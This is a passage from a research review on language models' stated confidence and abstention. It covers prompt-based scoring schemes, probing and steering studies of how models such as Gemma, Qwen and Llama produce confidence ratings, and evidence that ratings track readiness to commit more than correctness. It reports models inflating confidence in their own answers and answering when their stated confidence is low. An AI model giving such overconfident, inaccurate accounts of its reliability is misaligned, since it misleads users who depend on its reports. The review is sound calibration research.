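Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, counting an answer as declined if its stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows the effect on HLE for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by one plus the penalty to make them comparable across penalties. Declining every question scores 0.

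| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

On HLE, the threshold improved all ten models' scores, but every score remained below zero. Declining every question would have scored higher, so the improvement doesn't show that stated confidence identified the right questions to answer. GPT-5 nano gained the most, largely because its stated confidence was so low that the rule declined nearly every question. On GPQA Diamond, the best score with the threshold was only 0.007. GSM8K gives better evidence, because for eight of the ten models, applying the threshold scored higher than both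 the model's own decisions and declining everything, although the gains were small.

Some models' confidence did help separate their correct HLE answers from their wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash got roughly 40% of its answers right. As Wang and colleagues discarded more and more of its least confident answers, its accuracy on the rest averaged 53%. Discarding answers at random would have left it near 40%. GPT-4.1 mini's average under the same procedure was 5%, slightly below its overall accuracy, so its confidence didn't help.

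### Rewarding "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues got models to decline much more often. Their method, I-CALM, asks the model for its confidence, tells it the points for each outcome, and gives it five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The main version gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 70%.

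They removed each part in turn and tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last column, abstention informedness, is the share of wrong answers the model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. It is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 if its choices are unrelated to correctness.

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong among answers given | Abstention informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
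| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without points | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without request for confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Without the request for confidence, the model made fewer errors only because it declined far more questions, including many it would have answered correctly. Stating the points and adding the principles both made it more cautious, and it got better at choosing which answers to withhold.

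The reward for declining had more effect than the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1 and no principles in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 85% of the questions when declining earned nothing and 69% when it earned 0.4. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have raised the confidence the model needed to answer from 70% to above 99%, but the share of questions it declined among those it would have got wrong went from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward to 40 increased that share to 78%. At that reward the model should never answer, since a correct answer earns only 1 point, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

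A likely reason is that the penalty matters only to a model that estimates its chance of error and weighs the penalty by it. The reward is attached to the words "I don't know", so it can make that reply more likely without that estimate. Most of the change in coverage came from offering any reward at all, which fits this explanation. Coverage was 69% with a reward of 0.2 and 65% with a reward of 0.8, although the correct threshold for answering rises from 60% to 90%.

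The effect also depends on the model. Adding the 0.4 reward lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's coverage only from 85% to 84%. The principles mattered more, raising the model's abstention informedness from 0.22 to 0.38.

### An unused estimate or a separate report

A model that states 68% confidence but answers a question that requires 91% may have a usable estimate but no policy for acting on it. Or the process that produces the stated number may have little to do with the process that decides whether to answer. The number could then predict errors fairly well but reveal little about the information the decision is based on.

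In RiskEval, stated confidence stays stable as the penalty changes, which fits both explanations. A sound estimate shouldn't depend on the penalty, and a habit of saying 95 wouldn't either. Applying a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards improves scores, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because it tests whether an outsider can use the number rather than whether the model can. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions may fit some internal probability better than they fit its stated confidence.

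There is evidence that models' policy for when to abstain is part of the problem. In Moon's experiments, small models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability of being right. They would therefore fail to follow the rule even if their own estimates were good. This doesn't show that their stated confidence reflects those estimates.

Zong and colleagues also compared the models' own decisions under I-CALM with a cutoff on the confidence they stated under a plainer prompt, set so that both methods answered the same number of questions. The cutoff did better for GPT-5 mini, with an abstention informedness of 0.48 against 0.44. For Llama 3 8B, the model's own decisions did much better, at 0.49 against 0.28. Llama therefore seems to have used information that its stated confidence didn't reflect, although the difference in prompts may explain some of the gap.

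Under I-CALM, the model must begin with either an answer or "I don't know" and state its confidence afterwards, so the written number can't have guided the decision to answer or abstain. When GPT-5 mini declined and then gave a best guess, its stated confidence was often near 30%, but it may have stated a low number partly because it had just written "I don't know".

A better test would collect confidence in a separate conversation, with no option to decline, and then record the model's decisions on the same questions under a prompt that makes it decline a substantial share of them. RiskEval has too few abstentions for this. If confidence predicted both correctness and abstention, but the model still answered when its confidence was too low, the problem would seem to be its policy for when to answer. If confidence predicted only correctness, the model's decisions to answer or abstain would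 be largely separate from the confidence it states.

Even a strong match between stated confidence and decisions to abstain could come from question difficulty alone. Asking the same question repeatedly would help rule this out, since its difficulty stays fixed while the model's confidence and decisions may vary. Activation steering would be a more direct test. If steering the model to state lower confidence also made it abstain more often, stated confidence and abstention would share a cause. If only the stated confidence changed, the decision to abstain would depend on something else.

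## How a model produces its stated confidence

A model's behaviour alone can't show whether its stated confidence reflects the information it acts on. Several teams have therefore changed activations inside open models to find out how the models produce that confidence.

### Computed on request or stored in advance

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) sets out two hypotheses. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model doesn't assess its confidence until someone asks for it, and then computes a rating from the question and answer. Under the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model assesses its answer as it finishes writing it, stores the assessment and retrieves it when someone asks.

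The way a language model processes text makes it possible to test these hypotheses. Each token passes through a stack of layers (62 in Google's Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the study) and has its own activations at each layer. Attention lets a token's activations draw on information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The main prompt contains the question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, and then the request to choose one of ten confidence labels. The activations at the line break therefore can't reflect the request, so if they already determine the rating, Gemma assessed its answer without being asked to.

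Kumaran and colleagues focused on this line break and on the colon after the word "Confidence" at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. They used the token just after the line break as a control. The questions came from TriviaQA, and Gemma answered 77% of them correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

### Five interventions

For activation steering, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it rated "No chance". Adding this difference at the line break, one layer at a time, raised Gemma's ratings on other questions, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21–25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but at later layers (30–35), and had no effect at the control position. All 50 answers used to compute the difference were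 correct, so it reflects Gemma's stated confidence rather than whether it was right.

Activation patching copies activations from a normal run into a deliberately corrupted one. The researchers corrupted the run by replacing the answer's tokens with an average taken from other answers, which lowered Gemma's confidence from high to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, at layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the control position recovered none. Restoring them at the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because the model computes its rating directly from that position.

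Noising, the reverse test, replaces the activations at one position with their average over many questions and leaves the rest of the run intact. Noising at the line break partly disrupted the confidence ratings, most of all at layer 25. Noising at the colon also partly disrupted them, starting at about layer 30.

The swapping experiment replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the opposite swap raised a low rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts, so the line break must carry information about confidence itself, not only the content of the answer.

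Attention blocking stops information from passing directly from one token position to another. For this experiment, the researchers used a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, same as control | – |
| Colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
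| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The just-in-time hypothesis predicts that the colon needs to attend to the question and answer, but it evidently doesn't. In the experiments, information instead moves from the answer's tokens to the line break at around layers 21–25, and then to the colon at around layers 30–35.

This is probably not the only path. Restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism, not the only one. With the original long prompt, stopping the colon from reading the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information had already passed to the hundred or more tokens in between. Stopping all later tokens from reading the line break changed 20% of ratings.

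The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and largely for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but noising had no effect. Information about confidence had also built up towards the end of the model's written reasoning, so the model could presumably retrieve it from there when processing the colon.

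### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal merely summarizes the probabilities Gemma gave to the tokens of its answer. They computed six summaries of the token log-probabilities, including their average, minimum and variance. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering the last position before the answer, which produces the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating. They conclude that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that generated it.

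A separate evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The further 38% is variance in Gemma's stated confidence, so it could reflect a familiar topic or a habit of sounding sure as well as real evidence about the answer.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives better evidence that some of it is real. The researchers showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. Among the wrong answers, Gemma's stated confidence predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74) and a linear probe on the line break predicted this better (0.89), while token log-probabilities were no better than chance (0.48). Gemma therefore had some ability to recognize errors that its token probabilities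 didn't reflect, and its stated confidence conveyed only part of that ability. But Gemma still accepted 68% of its wrong answers as correct.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) started with information about accuracy and asked how it relates to the confidence a model states. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three open families, mainly base versions that had not been trained to follow instructions.

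Miao and Ungar asked a model to solve a problem. In a separate prompt, they asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to try. They trained a linear probe on activations from the first prompt to predict how often the model got the problem right in 50 attempts, and another on activations from the second prompt to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new problems, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. A weighted sum of activations therefore predicts both quantities fairly well.

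Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes it was below 0.04 at every layer, so moving the activations along the stated-confidence direction would leave the accuracy probe's prediction almost unchanged.

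This alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and many different probes may predict the same thing about equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for stated confidence and ten for accuracy. The two sets were about as far apart as random sets would be. When they removed the ten stated-confidence directions from the activations, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. It kept none when they removed its own ten directions.

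Orthogonal directions can still carry related information. For example, height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes, but taller people tend to be heavier. Here, the strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets of directions was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and reached 0.40 at its highest. The model's stated confidence is therefore only weakly related to the information about its accuracy.

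The result also depends on how the directions are calculated and what the prompt asks for. Miao and Ungar calculated a second pair of directions by subtracting average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, so the directions largely opposed each other. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is questionable because their prompt asks for the rating first, so the model hasn't written any reasoning when it states the number.

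### Steering the number towards accuracy

Miao and Ungar used the separation to correct the model's stated confidence. To find a direction that changes it, they first asked the model each question under 11 different instructions. In one, they told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and in another, to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. Both averages come from the same question, so the resulting direction can't reflect the question's difficulty, but it may mostly reflect how confident they told the model to sound.

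Adding or subtracting the direction effectively controlled stated confidence. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% with the direction added and 18% with it subtracted. A direction calculated from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on general knowledge questions, though only slightly in Qwen.

To correct the model's stated confidence, the researchers first use the accuracy probe to estimate its chance of solving a particular problem, converting the probe's output to a probability with a rescaling fitted on other problems. They then steer the model by the amount that, on average, makes it state that probability. On the mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures use the average of 50 ratings for each problem,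 so a single steered rating would be noisier.

Miao and Ungar describe poor calibration as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their correction shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy and that steering can move the stated number to match it. But the steered model states the estimate of a probe that the researchers trained on graded answers and rescaled, and they also chose the steering strength for each question. The correction therefore doesn't show that the model could have used the same information without their intervention.

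### What inflates the number

In each layer, attention heads carry information between positions, and an MLP block processes each position separately. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that raise stated confidence. They studied two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

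The researchers measured confidence using the scores the model gives to possible next tokens just before it states its rating. They subtracted the average score for a set of low numbers from the average score for a set of high numbers. They then replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one. In some cases this sharply lowered the difference, and they used these cases to trace which components were responsible.

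In Qwen, MLP blocks in layers 24–35 of 36 mattered most. Eight of the top ten components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two sets. In Llama, two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several middle and late MLP blocks mattered. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million in each model, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

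Zhao and colleagues then intervened on just the top ten components. One method replaced each component's output with a fixed average. The other subtracted from the output part of an "overconfidence direction", which is the average difference between the component's output after the model's own wrong answer and its output after the correct one. The table gives the ECE before and after the intervention, using whichever method worked better for each model and set of questions.

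| Model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |

The gains were large on PopQA's factual questions and smaller on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Subtracting too much of the direction usually made calibration worse again.

Zhao and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC, so the gains may come only from lowering nearly every rating. They also tried Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to rescale the model's stated confidence without changing the model. It gave a lower ECE than their interventions in all four settings where they compared the two. The experiments are therefore more useful as evidence about where the inflation comes from than as a way to correct it.

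The researchers also tested what these components respond to. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced answers like this one in four ways and measured how much Qwen's preference for high numbers changed.

| Replacement | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
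| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Qwen's stated confidence fell by about the same amount whether the replacement answer was true, false or absurd. In these cases, Qwen stated high confidence in an answer because it had given that answer itself.

This explanation is incomplete, because the researchers had picked cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and a different group of components was responsible. The two groups shared none of their top ten components. Qwen's stated confidence is therefore sometimes sensitive to the truth.

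A model may also state high confidence by default. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. When the clues left two boxes possible, the model should have been unsure whether the object was in a particular one. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these puzzles when it answered in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

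They found no dedicated mechanism for certainty, but a small group of features (patterns that a second network extracts from the activations) produced words such as "might". Tripling the strength of 20 of these features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in confidence stated in words and turned 30 of 82 unwarranted answers into "I don't know". It corrected only one of the 241 errors in numerical ratings, because the model already gave the top rating an average probability of 95%. At least in this small model, uncertainty is least likely to show in a numerical rating.

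### Whether the findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as an automatic self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar, and also Zhao and colleagues, describe it as a number disconnected from accuracy. Much of this disagreement arises because their experiments measured different things.

Miao and Ungar's models rated their confidence before answering, so they had no answer to evaluate and no stored evaluation to retrieve. The result therefore concerns a forecast about a question, unlike the signal stored in Gemma, which concerns a particular answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence stated after answering tends to be better calibrated and more predictive of correctness than confidence stated beforehand, although the improvement is generally modest.

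Zhao and colleagues studied ratings given after an answer, but they looked at the position where the model outputs the number, and mostly at late layers. A model could store a fairly informative assessment at the end of its answer and then inflate it before stating a number. The depths fit this account, since the stored signal reaches the colon token about halfway through Gemma's network, while the blocks that inflate confidence in Qwen are in the last third. But none of these studies traced both steps in the same model, and the stored assessment might also be inflated from the start.

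One disagreement is harder to explain this way. If a model evaluates its answer, its confidence should change when the answer does. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared the confidence the models would state for each. For most pairs of answers to the same question, the confidence hardly differed. This contradicts the idea that models in general evaluate how well an answer fits the question.

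The patching experiment on Gemma 3 27B doesn't settle the matter, since it replaced the answer with a meaningless average rather than a plausible alternative. The follow-up comes closer, because it had Gemma 3 judge answers it hadn't written. Gemma 3 distinguished correct answers from even plausible wrong ones better than it distinguished its own right and wrong answers. However, it gave a yes-or-no verdict, not a confidence rating.

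The most likely explanation is that the models differ. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.53 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B. A model whose confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones can't be evaluating them very well. Seo and colleagues also found that training Gemma 2 to state different confidence for right and wrong answers to the same question raised its AUROC to 0.77.

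There is thus fairly strong evidence that some models assess an answer before anyone asks them to, and that this assessment helps determine the confidence they state. The evidence that the assessment is accurate is much weaker. Gemma's steering direction came entirely from correct answers, so it shifts the model's confidence with correctness held fixed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) goes further and concludes that the state stored after an answer is more closely related to whether the model will stand by the answer than to whether the answer is right.

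## Whether stated confidence reports correctness or readiness to commit

A model's readiness to stand by an answer and its chance of being right are usually correlated, so a confidence rating could reflect either one. To find out which, a researcher needs to know how the model rated an answer, whether the answer was right, and whether the model later stood by it. Dharshan Kumaran, who also led the research on Gemma's stored confidence, collected all three in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026).

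### Rating first and deciding later

In the first phase, a model answers a question. In a separate request, it then sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using one of ten confidence labels or a number from 0 to 100. Nothing in this phase mentions abstaining, so the option to abstain can't affect the rating. In the second phase, the model sees the question and answer again in a new request and chooses between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. This request omits the rating, so the model can't copy its decision from it.

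Kumaran first tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without written reasoning. The models answered SimpleQA questions with four options and questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options. For comparison, Kumaran used log-probability confidence, rescaled on separate questions.

Each signal gets two AUROC scores on the same answers. The correctness score measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the abstention score measures how well it separates answers the model later withheld from those it gave. Kumaran calls the abstention score minus the correctness score the decision–truth gap. A positive gap means the signal predicts abstention better than correctness.

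The table shows both scores on SimpleQA, with confidence stated as a label.

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstention | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

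Stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted fairly well which answers the model would later withhold. In an earlier experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helps predict abstention even when log-probability confidence is known.

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, abstention prompt and rating format, the average gap for stated confidence was +0.16. For log-probability confidence, available in 23 combinations, the average was about zero, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o both had a clear positive gap on SimpleQA. The combinations are not independent, since they reuse the same models and questions.

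The standard abstention prompt, like the prompt in that earlier experiment, warned that some questions had no correct option. When Kumaran repeated the second phase without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The gap remained, with a median of +0.16 for confidence labels.

It also appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B with reasoning, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-Oss-120B. They answered four question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, and saw their own written reasoning again both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to give it. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, again with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, where stated confidence hardly predicted abstention.

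### How a cutoff can produce the gap

A positive gap can appear even if stated confidence reflects only the chance of being right. Suppose a model gives honest, well-calibrated estimates for ten answers and declines whenever its estimate is below 65%.

| Estimate | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
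| Decision | give | give | give | give | give | decline | decline | decline | decline | decline |

The estimates average 60%, and six of the ten answers are right. Every answer the model declines to give has a lower estimate than every answer it gives, so the abstention AUROC is 1. The right answer has the higher estimate in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the correctness AUROC is 0.83 and the gap is +0.17.

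This imaginary model has no separate readiness to commit, yet its gap is about as large as the average gap Kumaran found. The gap arises because the estimate and the cutoff fully determine the model's decision, while an answer with an 80% chance of being right is still sometimes wrong. Real models follow any cutoff less strictly, which would make the gap smaller.

This explanation could hold even though log-probability confidence shows no gap. A cutoff produces a gap mainly in the signal closest to whatever the model applies the cutoff to. If a model reviews its finished answer both to rate its confidence and to decide whether to abstain, its stated confidence will show the gap, but the log-probabilities from when it generated the answer may not. This is true even if the review is a real assessment of whether the answer is correct.

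### Removing what the two signals share

Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, and the gap comes from the cutoff. In the second, stated confidence is the sum of an estimate of correctness and a tendency to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

The test uses log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence that its answer is right. For each model and question set, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from log-probability confidence, then subtracts the prediction from the stated confidence to get a residual. For example, if answers with a log-probability confidence of 70% usually get a stated confidence of 85%, and the model states 95% for one of them, the residual is +10 points. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate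 based on the same evidence, the residual should predict nothing. If it also contains a tendency to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

For the four non-reasoning models, each tested on two question sets, the part of the label ratings that log-probability confidence could not explain had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When Kumaran did the reverse and removed what stated confidence could explain from log-probability confidence, the residual still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

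The medians hide large differences between models. On SimpleQA, the residual kept about 90% of the label ratings' above-chance ability to predict abstention for Gemma 4, but only 17% for GPT-4o. Most of the information in GPT-4o's labels about its decisions was therefore already in its log-probabilities. For GPT-4o's numerical ratings, the residual kept 52%.

The pattern fits the second account, but the inference depends on how well log-probabilities measure the evidence. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) describe the general problem in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether private tutoring improves grades after controlling for family income, but has recorded income only as "high" or "low". Richer families within each group buy more tutoring, so tutoring will seem to improve grades even if only income does. Westfall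 and Yarkoni show that such false findings are most common when samples are large and the control is moderately reliable, with error rates approaching 100% in some cases.

Log-probability confidence may capture only part of the model's evidence. The rest would then stay in the residual of stated confidence and predict abstention, even if the model had no separate tendency to commit. Kumaran replies that leftover evidence should also predict correctness, and the residual doesn't. In several cases its AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, meaning that answers with unexpectedly high stated confidence were more often wrong.

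That is a reasonable reply, but the scores below 0.5 are weaker evidence than they look. When a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, subtracting a multiple of log-probability confidence leaves little except log-probability confidence with its sign reversed. Gemma 4 is an extreme example, stating 100 for 98.6% of its answers on MMLU-Pro. Log-probability confidence had a correctness AUROC of 0.80 there, and the residual of the numerical ratings had one of about 0.22, close to the 0.20 that an exact reversal would give. Kumaran sets this case aside as degenerate. A milder version of the effect could also lower the correctness scores for label ratings, which often cluster near the top of the scale. But it would lower the abstention scores too, so it can't explain why the residual still predicts abstention.

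Even if log-probabilities measured the evidence perfectly, the residual couldn't distinguish a tendency to commit from an error of judgement that affects both the rating and the decision. It can expose noise that affects only the rating. But a model might overestimate its knowledge of football, and so give its football answers high ratings and rarely withhold them, whether they are right or wrong. Because this error is unrelated to the evidence and affects both the rating and the decision, the residual would predict abstention and not correctness, even though the rating would still be the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

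Such shared errors are plausible here because the rating and the decision come from very similar prompts. Both prompts include the question and the model's earlier answer and ask for a judgement, whereas the log-probabilities come from the model's answering the question. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and that stated confidence contains some information about truth. The claim that survives this objection is that stated confidence follows the model's later decision more closely than it follows the truth.

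### Whether log-probabilities measure the evidence

Independent work gives some support for treating log-probabilities as a measure of evidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models that accept images two-way choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They controlled how strongly each picture favoured one answer and measured the difference between the scores the model gave the two answers just before choosing. This difference determines the log-probability confidence.

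If the difference reflects the model's internal evidence, it should predict which answers are right even among pictures of equal difficulty. As the pictures get easier, the difference should also grow for right answers and shrink for wrong ones, because a model normally gets an easy picture wrong only when its internal evidence slightly favors the wrong answer.

The researchers found both patterns in nearly every combination of model and picture task. They also found them when Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B judged which of two cities had more people, which requires recalling facts, as SimpleQA does. With blurred pictures of more complicated scenes, the score difference still predicted correctness, but it didn't shrink for wrong answers as the pictures became clearer. The researchers leave open whether the score difference measures evidence in these pictures, since nobody knows how blur should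 affect the evidence for each answer. The same uncertainty applies to SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, where experimenters don't control how much evidence the model has.

Log-probabilities are a much worse control in reasoning models, as Kumaran concedes. By the time such a model writes its final answer, the reasoning has usually already determined that answer, so its probability is close to 100% even if the reasoning raised doubts. Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting off the reasoning shortly before its end and asking for the current answer, or by reading the probabilities just after the reasoning ended. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probabilities in four of the seven combinations where both were available.

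After Kumaran removed both log-probability confidence and actual correctness from the reasoning models' ratings, the residual kept a median of 87% of the ratings' ability to predict abstention. But subtracting a signal that contains little information removes little. The residual kept only 36% for Gemini 3 Flash on SimpleQA, where log-probabilities were fairly informative (AUROC 0.69), and 98% for Qwen on a set of hard graduate-level questions, where they were close to chance (0.56). The results therefore give little support to the explanation that the gap in reasoning models comes from a separate tendency to commit, although the gap itself is well supported.

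### The decision in the activations

Kumaran also looked for the two quantities inside Gemma 4 31B, at the token immediately after its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 stores, at the equivalent position, the signal that shapes its stated confidence. Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's activations at this token for 2,000 SimpleQA questions, before any mention of abstaining, and trained two linear probes at each layer. One predicted whether the answer was right, and the other whether Gemma would later withhold it.

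| Model | Probe for correctness, best AUROC | Probe for later decision, best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.95 |

In Gemma 4, the probe for correctness did about as well as a combination of the label rating, the numerical rating and log-probability confidence. The probe for the decision beat the same combination by about 0.12. The activations after the answer therefore contain information about what Gemma will do that its confidence scores don't fully capture.

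The contrast between 0.94 for Gemma's decision and 0.66 for correctness is less informative because the two targets differ in how much a probe could detect. Gemma's activations produce its decision, so a probe has a good chance of finding it there in advance. Correctness depends on facts about the world, and no probe can recover what Gemma never learned. The low score for correctness may mostly show that Gemma has little information about which of its SimpleQA answers are wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals in a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, where a probe separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944.

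Kumaran tested whether the question alone predicts the decision. At the last token of the question, before the answer options, the decision probe reached only 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears later. That information may not come from committing to an answer, because the model also reads the four options between the two probed positions.

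The directions of the two Gemma 4 probes were almost exactly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Miao and Ungar reported a similar separation between accuracy and stated confidence in smaller models. In both cases, near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence, and the direction of a probe that predicts correctness poorly is also uncertain.

Gemma 4's answers fell into two clusters along the decision direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma abstained. If this split is real, the model's state after the answer is closer to a yes-or-no decision than to a probability. The model would then have little information for adjusting its decision when a prompt asks for a stricter or looser threshold. However, fitting a probe with thousands of inputs to 2,000 answers can exaggerate such a split.

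Probes trained to detect truth may also track commitment. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on the first turn of a conversation, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. This evidence is correlational because the study did no steering.

### Steering the decision

Kumaran did test causation in Gemma 4, using activation steering. To get a stated-confidence direction, Kumaran subtracted the average activations for the 100 answers with the lowest stated confidence from those for the 100 with the highest. Kumaran calculated a second direction the same way from log-probability confidence. The two partly overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. Kumaran then removed the stated-confidence direction's component along the log-probability direction, and added or subtracted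 the remainder at the end of the abstention prompt, where Gemma decides whether to abstain.

Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate on 200 other questions. Steering towards high confidence lowered it less, probably because Gemma rarely abstained to begin with. The part specific to log-probability confidence also changed the abstention rate.

This is the best evidence that stated confidence and abstention share a cause in Gemma 4, rather than both merely following the difficulty of the question. It doesn't show that the shared cause is a readiness to commit, because an internal estimate of correctness, accurate or not, would have the same effect. What remains after removing the log-probability direction may still contain information about correctness. The result also comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, too close for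 Kumaran to separate their effects.

### What stated confidence can stand in for

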